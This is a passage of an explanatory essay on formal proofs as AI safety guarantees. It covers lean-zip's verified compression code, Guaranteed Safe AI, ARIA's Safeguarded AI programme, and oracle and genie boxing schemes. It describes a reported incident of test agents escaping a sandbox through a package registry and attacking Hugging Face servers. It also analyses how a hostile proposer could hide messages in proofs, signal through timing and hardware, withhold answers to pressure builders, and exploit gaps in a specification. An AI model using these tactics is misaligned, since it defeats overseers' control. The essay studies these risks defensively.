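The builders can make the same kind of mistake about what people want. If u measures only how much water reaches the town, the proposer can prove that bypassing the filters is an improvement.

### What the proofs about lean-zip covered

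This gap should be easiest to close in software, because people designed everything a program runs on. In early 2026, ten AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about the result, lean-zip. De Moura (2026) described the code in his slides, *Lean*, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than one gigabyte. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. Other proofs cover the compression format and a checksum that detects damaged data.

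kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that April. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that an AI agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and gave the rest to Claude. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs. It made about 106 million runs in 19 hours.

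| Part | What the proofs covered | What Claude found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | The original data comes back, for inputs under one gigabyte | No memory errors |
| Archive reader | Nothing | A small file can crash the program |
| Lean's runtime | Nothing | A buffer overflow |

The archive reader opens ZIP files. Each file includes a figure for how much compressed data it holds, and the reader requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a figure of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had written a specification for the archive reader. Trying to prove that it never requests more data than the file contains would have exposed the fault, because the proof would have failed.

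The buffer overflow was in the runtime that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. On a 64-bit computer this sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program could then write far beyond them. No theorem about lean-zip's functions could have revealed this, because the theorems treat those functions as mathematics and assume that the unverified runtime carries them out correctly.

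The result still counts in favour of verification. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. But it credited Lean's type system, so the absence of memory errors is not evidence for the theorems in particular.

A verified controller at the pumping station could fail in the same two ways. A malformed sensor message could crash it if the proofs covered only what happens after the message is read, and a fault in the runtime could corrupt a correctly calculated command.

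### Where the risk goes after a proof

Kang and Kim ask what can still go wrong once somebody has proved a system safe. They list four conditions that the proof depends on and does not establish:

| Condition | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verifier accepts only real proofs | The accepted text may not be a proof |
| The theory T is consistent | T may prove a false safety statement |
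| The mathematical definitions are adequate | The theorem may be true without meaning "safe" |
| The model matches the deployed system | The model may be safe while the real system is not |

Consistency is enough for T here, because a finite calculation would refute any false safety statement.

The first three conditions also apply in mathematics, where thousands of proofs share the same checker, theory and definitions. The fourth applies only to deployed systems, and each system needs its own comparison with its model, which cannot be made by a proof in T. lean-zip's archive reader failed the third condition because nobody had defined what it should do, and the runtime failed the fourth.

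Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth with a security failure from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents built on an unreleased model on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The agents could download software packages through a registry, the only component with limited internet access. They escaped through it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry could only fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. OpenAI had no proof that the environment was secure, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

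### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to the physical world anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of an AI more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can prove a falsehood. They would let untrusted AI systems recommend actions only with safety proofs, which trusted hardware would check. This would apply the suggester-verifier arrangement to much of the economy. To stop terrorists from making a virus, for example, DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI would not operate without a proof of safety.

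Their plan assumes that physical, digital and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". It also replaces most neural networks in the final product, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. AI would discover a useful method, then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes how his group's software extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network as Python code. The group then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. Addition is a convenient example because its specification requires no model of the world.

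Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader and more cautious version. Their 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides this collectively.
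- A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the 2014 agent, EU contains the first two parts, with P describing the world and u describing what people want. Separating P from u lets hydrologists examine the model of the world while residents debate how much flood risk they will accept. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, such as one flood in 10,000 years, rather than a proof of perfect safety.

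The argument for a world model is that tests don't show how a system will behave when conditions change. If a driverless car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade with the help of better theory. The comparison supports modelling, but bridge engineers rely on estimates and safety margins rather than proofs that a bridge will stand.

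### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme under David Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI to keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

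The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled its machine-learning track because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Then it dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the pace of AI progress as the reason.

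Nora Ammann took over as director in spring 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the revised plan, she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, by September 2026 it was accepting rolling applications for work on verified security software, and some of its theory projects had finished while others continued.

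The best-documented work on physical systems concerns medicine supply chains. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This is useful groundwork, but it does not yet show that a proof can make a real supply chain safe. The move to cybersecurity does not show that such proofs are impossible, because ARIA's stated reasons were urgency and faster feedback, but it does mean that the programme will first test its methods where the world is easiest to model.

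### Can anyone model biology or society?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has obtained one for a machine's behaviour in the physical world. For instance, engineers verified the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance only against faults in the program itself, and proved nothing about the landing or about whether a short circuit would stop the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

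The DNA synthesiser is a much harder case. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus will affect people, we would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need detailed starting data, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Society is no easier to model, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. A model of misinformation would therefore have to predict who will use a picture and how.

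In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a popular software-testing tool, says that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort examining specific threats directly. He also doubts that verified software can replace neural networks at the tasks they do best.

Part of this criticism applies to an unnecessarily ambitious goal. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that a synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens. That proof requires comparing sequences, not simulating the body. However, the machine might still make a dangerous virus that the proof doesn't cover.

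Omohundro similarly replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, starting with infrastructure such as cryptography and computer hardware. He also argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Another commenter answers that nobody could work out from those laws how water freezes under pressure without having observed ice. Engineers rely on measurements for each kind of problem and build in generous margins for whatever their models leave out.

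A third commenter points out that, even when everything is software, programmers can specify what a program should do much more easily than they can specify that it must not harm anything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the other side of the world. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of every computer the program might reach.

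Even if a model is good, the actual machine may not match it. Dickson asks how the buyer of a synthesiser with a safety proof could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof and contain no hidden back door. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. The pumping station's builders are better placed than a buyer, since they can inspect their own equipment, but they have to keep inspecting it because pumps wear out.

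### Models that allow too much

An imprecise model can support a safety proof as long as it allows everything the real system can do. It may also allow many things that never happen. Dalrymple and colleagues call this conservative overapproximation, and the shield for the hot water tank relied on such a model. Dickson's demand for exact simulation is therefore too strong for a rule like "never overflow", although somebody still has to establish that the real inflow stays within the model's limits.

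The pumping station's builders could account for silt by letting q be the chance that the water is silty and valuing slowing the pump at 0.70 − 0.60q. If they know nothing about q, this value could be as low as 0.10, so the proposer has no proof and the agent waits. If a sensor shows clear water and the builders can justify assuming that q is at most 0.1, the value is at least 0.64 and the proposal passes.

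They could even make an allowance for events that nobody has thought of. Suppose such events have a probability of at most ε, and that in the worst case they make the proposal worth 0 and waiting worth 1. A proof for slowing the pump in the original model, without silt, would then require

0.70(1 − ε) ≥ 0.50(1 − ε) + ε.

This holds for any ε up to one-sixth. Diverting the load, which is worth only 0.51, would pass only for ε up to just under 1%. The allowance therefore screens out proposals whose advantage is too small to trust. But its size is a guess about the world. With an allowance of 10%, slowing the pump would still have passed, even though silt made it the worse action.

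Conservative models are also a bigger problem for this agent than for a system with a fixed safety limit. Proving that a tank never overflows requires only an upper limit on the water level, but proving that a proposal is at least as good as waiting requires a lower limit on the proposal's value and an upper limit on the value of waiting. Each added uncertainty can lower the first limit and raise the second, until the proposer can't prove anything but the fallback.

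### Watching for a wrong model

The agent can also check the model while it acts. Ammann's plan includes run-time monitoring, which compares observations with the model's predictions, and systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. At the pumping station, the model would predict a range for the pressure in the main pipe at half speed. As silt settled, the pressure would leave that range. The monitor could detect this without any information about silt, and return the pump to full speed while the flow was still strong enough to clear the pipe.

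Monitoring works only if it detects a problem while there is still time to correct it. An agent that has slowed a pump can speed it up again, but it can't restore the water in a reservoir it drained because its model overestimated how fast the river would refill it. Builders could therefore require stronger evidence for actions that the agent cannot reverse.

The backup controller must also be safe when the model is wrong. If its safety proof uses the same model, the observation that triggers the switch also casts doubt on that proof. Running the pump at full speed is a reasonable backup against silt because it works whether or not the water is clear. It would be a poor backup if the surprising pressure came from a cracked pipe, and the monitor might not be able to distinguish a cracked pipe from silt.

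## What can a badly motivated proposer still do with proofs that pass?

Even with a perfect verifier and an accurate EU, the proposer decides which acceptable action the agent takes. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people can validate a safety proof whatever the aims of the AI system that wrote it, but those aims still determine which valid proof the system hands over.

For an observation o, let S(o) be the acceptable set of actions with a valid proof. The theory, EU and the fallback policy fix this set, and the proposer cannot enlarge it. But if the proposer ranks actions by a utility function v of its own, it will submit whichever action in S(o) has the highest v. The default is always in S(o), and if T is sound, nothing in the set is worse, so

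the lowest EU in S(o) = EU(o, fallback(o)).

The builders can count on this lowest value and nothing more.

The pumping station's proposer favours computing time, so its v is highest for diverting the load. It may find a proof for repairing the pump (0.70) within a second, discard it and submit the proof for diverting (0.51). The guarantee holds because diverting is still better than waiting (0.50).

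### Counting the proposer's influence in bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally available options. Since k such choices can single out one of 2ᵏ options, choosing one of N options takes log₂ N bits. Three actions are acceptable for the vibrating pump, so the proposer has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of influence over what the station does. Returning an error doesn't increase that influence, because the agent then waits, which is already one of the three actions.

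Over several steps, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. Two vibrations allow 3 × 3 = 9 sequences of actions, or 3.17 bits. A thousand vibrations allow about 1,585 bits, enough for 198 bytes of text. A single detailed proposal can also carry many bits. Suppose a new pumping schedule sets a speed for each half-hour of the day, and any of four speeds would leave the proof valid. The proposer then has 4⁴⁸ acceptable schedules, and the choice of one can carry 96 bits.

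Bits measure how selective the proposer can be. If one in a million acceptable actions has some unusual property, a proposer with 20 bits of choice can probably find one that does, whereas an action chosen at random would almost never have it.

Bits don't measure harm, which can depend on a single choice. In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024), a reader imagines an AI system that plans a cure for cancer and needs a database. Two common ones would do equally well, but one has a history of shipping with default passwords. The system picks that one, and outsiders get in and copy the system. Another reader objects that this takes far more than one bit, because a system with one bit can choose only between two complete plans, and two randomly sampled plans will hardly ever differ in just the database. That is true of a random sample, but the pumping station's acceptable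 set isn't one. The builders could easily leave the agent with two proposals that differ in exactly one important respect.

### Keeping quiet

If a proposer has a proof but returns an error, the station loses at most the gain from the best provable action, which is 0.20 for the vibrating pump. The builders get no benefit from the proposer, but they still get their fallback.

Silence is more dangerous if people react to it. Suppose the proposer submits nothing for a year, and the builders conclude that the target theorem is too demanding. They weaken it to allow actions up to 0.10 worse than waiting, which may be why the proposer submitted nothing. Fischer warns of the same problem when a system withholds its answers until its users relax a safety constraint. Builders can guard against this by deciding beforehand how they will respond to a long run of failures.

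The proposer can also send a message by choosing which questions to answer, at one bit per question, because anyone who watches the agent can see when it submits nothing. One of Fischer's readers thinks an AI system could maybe take over the world with a kilobyte sent this way, which would take about 8,000 questions.

### Looking for mistakes in EU

A proposer that withholds good actions leaves the station no worse off than its fallback would, but one that exploits a mistake in EU, such as the missing silt, can leave it much worse off.

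Suppose one in 1,000 acceptable actions is acceptable only because of such a mistake. A proposer indifferent to these mistakes will submit one of those actions about once in 1,000 proposals, but a hostile proposer can submit one every time, using only about 10 bits of choice. The builders would therefore learn little about how EU will hold up against a hostile proposer by testing it on typical proposals.

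Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help either. The researchers behind *Algebraic World Model* (2026) planted errors in three formal game models and in the theorems and proofs about them, then compared two ways of checking:

| Planted error | Found by a checker written in Python | Found by Lean and a separate audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean versions of the model differ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
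| Theorem holds only because nothing meets its conditions | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Theorem about the wrong goal or model version | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Nine of the 12 invalid proofs would have supported conclusions that were false in the game, so checking the proofs was worthwhile. However, neither method found any wrong rules.

Language models already exploit theorems with contradictory conditions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of competition problems. The problem concerns an infinite word of a's and b's that repeats with a minimal period N. The conditions in the formal version contradicted each other because shifting any word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period smaller than N. A model derived the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem without solving the actual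 problem. Lean's kernel was right to accept the proof, and the benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

The model didn't need bad motives, because a search for any valid proof can end at a gap like this. Deliberate attacks on the checker seem to be rarer. Breitner (2026), who created the verified checker con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

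The definition of EU could have a similar gap. Calculating expected utility given an observation involves dividing by the probability of that observation. Suppose the builders' model gives probability 0 to a reading that a broken sensor can produce. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so after that reading every action could have an expected utility of 0. The target theorem for flooding the station would then be 0 ≥ 0, so a hostile proposer could wait for the sensor to break and then prove it.

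### Messages in proofs and signals from the hardware

Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a hostile genie, far smarter than all human scientists combined, in a bottle with a filter that could let through only valid proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano thinks this is unsafe, because the genie could choose a proof that also contains a threat or a trick to gain more influence. Whoever writes a proof can choose the names, the order of the lemmas and often the whole approach. The proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified has 17 million lines, so one free choice between two options in each line would leave room for about 2 megabytes of hidden text.

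A message hidden in a proof works only if it reaches a reader. In a suggester-verifier agent, the verifier can delete each proof after checking it, so that nobody outside the agent sees it. But the builders would then be unable to spot a wrong definition by noticing an odd-looking proof.

So far, mathematicians have in practice received little more than the one-bit answer "yes" on the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that Terence Tao places the proof at the far end of a range from readable proofs to ones that exist only in Lean.

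The proposer's computer also affects the world while it runs. It draws power, gives off heat and emits faint radio waves, and the proposer can influence when it finishes. If the agent acts as soon as a proof passes, a proposer with a ten-minute limit can choose which of 600 seconds to finish in, which gives it another 9.2 bits. Christiano removes this freedom by having the filter accept messages for ten minutes and always report at the ten-minute mark. The response to a vibrating pump would then take ten minutes even if the proof took one second. The builders have to physically shield the computer against radio leaks, because a target theorem about pumps doesn't cover them.

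### The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle

In this literature, an "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly in note form, about how far one would have to restrict an oracle to make it safe. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

Alice thinks that an AI which only answers questions is obviously safer than one that acts. Bob replies that somebody still has to give it the goal of only answering questions, and that it would be less useful for protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. The rest of the conversation follows a pattern, in which Alice adds a restriction and Bob finds a way round it:

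- Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves.
- Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says it can manipulate the people who read its answers.
- Alice won't tell it about people. Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code.
- Alice limits each answer to a few bits, delivered at a fixed time. Bob asks what anyone could learn from so little.
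- Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob says the answer could steer the world towards a future hostile AI with which this one is cooperating.

In Alice's final design, people choose the theorems beforehand. The AI sends a proof in ZF to a verifier, which outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

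This bit is safer than the one from comparing two policies, because there the AI can name either policy, whatever the truth. Here, it can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it has. The people who chose the theorem can also plan for both outputs before they switch the AI on.

The AI also can't make the theorem provable by announcing that it is. Publishing a forecast, however, can make it come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows this with 26 invented companies. When an oracle publishes a forecast of a company's profit, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason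 to inflate its forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing could pick whichever wording makes its answer come true.

Bob's remaining complaint is that Alice's box is useless. She suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, and he asks how that would save the world. He says that researchers at MIRI have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted while being unsure whether ZF proved it, "except for maybe 7 days at a time". In his view, the box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems.

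Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too, such as a design for an agent with a proof that it has some good property. Bob finds this alarming because the AI could choose, from all the designs with that property, one with a flaw that nobody had thought to rule out. A design written in 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 could carry up to 6,644 bits of information instead of one.

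By this standard, a suggester-verifier agent is closer to the design that alarms Bob, because its builders fix the form of the target theorem but the proposer fills in the action.

### Is a one-bit prover useless?

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's own example, in November 2026. The statement was already in Lean's library, as her design requires. This supports Bob's concession that such a box could advance mathematics a great deal, but it doesn't answer his objection, because the truth of the hypothesis doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI.

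His claim that people rarely know in advance which theorem they need has held up less well. Breitner writes that verified checkers were always clearly the real fix for the faults in Lean's kernel that summer. People wanted the theorem "this program never accepts a false proof" before anyone had proved it for a Lean checker, and a yes-or-no answer about an existing program would have been valuable. The same is true of "this controller never runs the pump above its limit". But if the AI also writes the program, it chooses among all the programs that satisfy the theorem, so it again has a large influence.

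*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 uses related to AI alignment, including a quantum-resistant encryption scheme, an image generator that provably never reproduces its training images, and the best chip for a given AI task. Readers replied that nobody can state many of these as theorems. One noted that researchers had spent years trying to formally specify the task of making diamond, and that a system able to specify it would be more than a theorem prover. The author conceded that only two or three of the uses were practical with the systems expected in the near future, but maintained that this was enough to refute the claim that provers would not help at all. Several of the uses also require an object with some property rather than a yes-or-no answer.

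So the one-bit box has real but narrow uses. Bob's charge matters less for the pumping station, because its agent only has to look after pumps, not save the world. Arbital's more general advice to describe concretely how one would use a restricted AI does apply, since working out the details often shows that the plan is either unsafe or not useful.

### What it costs to narrow the choice

The pumping station's builders could come closest to Alice's design by naming the action themselves. The proposer would then only have to prove that repairing is at least as good as waiting. This leaves it one bit of influence, the choice of whether to supply the proof, and withholding the proof would only lead to the fallback. But the agent could never do anything its builders had not thought of.

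They could instead demand a larger improvement. If an action must beat waiting by at least 0.05, diverting no longer qualifies, and repairing only just does, because it was proved earlier to be worth at least 0.55. But the agent would then have to give up every smaller gain, even when nothing better is available.

A demand for near-optimality is stricter. It requires a proof that no other action is better by more than some margin ε:

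for every action b, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, b) − ε.

With ε at 0.05, only rebuilding the control system, at 0.90, meets this standard. The agent can't get a proof about rebuilding, so it waits and misses the 0.20 it could have got from the repair.

A high threshold also favours actions that EU mistakenly rates too highly. Suppose that, of 10,000 acceptable actions, ten are rated 0.97 by mistake and the best of the others is rated 0.90. Requiring an action to be within 0.05 of the best would leave only those ten. Fischer therefore wants the threshold low enough that most answers that meet it are safe.

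**A fixed order.** Another approach takes the choice away from the proposer by accepting only the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first among the shortest. It is hard to know which proof that is. Christiano's scheme finds it through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first are whether there is a proof of length 1, of length 2 and so on. The next are whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and so on through the whole text. Each question goes to a new genie, which is destroyed if it fails to supply a proof, and the filter reports only whether a proof arrived. Every genie wants to survive, so it supplies a proof if it can, and no genie selects the final text.

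This takes about two questions per bit. A faster version needs about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols. It finds the proof's length by repeated halving, then adds random conditions that each rule out half of the candidates. If there are 1,024 candidates, ten conditions leave about one, and the last genie can send only that one.

Christiano later wrote that the scheme doesn't work, because the genies could coordinate. Suppose they all favour a proof that contains a harmful message and begins with 1. The genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 knows one but stays silent, and the questioner moves on to the harmful proof. The silent genie is destroyed, so it must value something else above its own survival. Christiano at first thought he could rule this out by giving each genie a simple enough goal. His readers replied that the genies could predict one another's reasoning and settle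 on a common plan without communicating.

**A random draw.** Fischer uses a random function to sort the possible answers into m groups, and only answers in one group count. If there are 10¹² acceptable answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, and m is 10⁸, about 10,000 acceptable answers remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 1 in 100,000. Picking at random among the proposer's own submissions achieves little, because the proposer can submit ten versions of the same plan.

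The proposer now has a harder search, but someone has to choose m without knowing either number. With only three acceptable actions, as for the vibrating pump, the method is useless. It also gets weaker with repetition. If the agent makes a new draw for each of 100,000 decisions, and each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of letting a dangerous answer through, a proposer that waits has a 63% chance of getting at least one opportunity.

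The reader with the database example doubts that dangerous answers are rare. Most plans for a computer system have a security hole unless their author works hard to prevent one, so even a random plan may be unsafe. Fischer answers that ordinary security holes are easier to deal with than a superintelligent adversary, and that removing the adversary's choice is already a large gain.

The agent could run several proposers and take the action with the highest proven lower bound on its expected utility. If one honest proposer submits the repair with a bound of 0.55, the agent will choose it no matter how many others offer only diverting. But if a dishonest proposer finds a mistake in EU and uses it to prove a bound of 0.97, the agent will take that proposer's action instead. Competition between proposers therefore protects against withholding but makes mistakes in EU more dangerous.

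The proposers may also work together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people are confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. People could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check the first oracle's half of the answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the second.

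**A shorter list of actions.** Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. At the pumping station, a list of eight reviewed actions would limit the proposer to 3 bits per decision. The list would probably not include rebuilding the control system, since the builders can't review every possible design in advance. They would also have to consider how the actions combine, and eight actions allow more than a billion sequences of ten.
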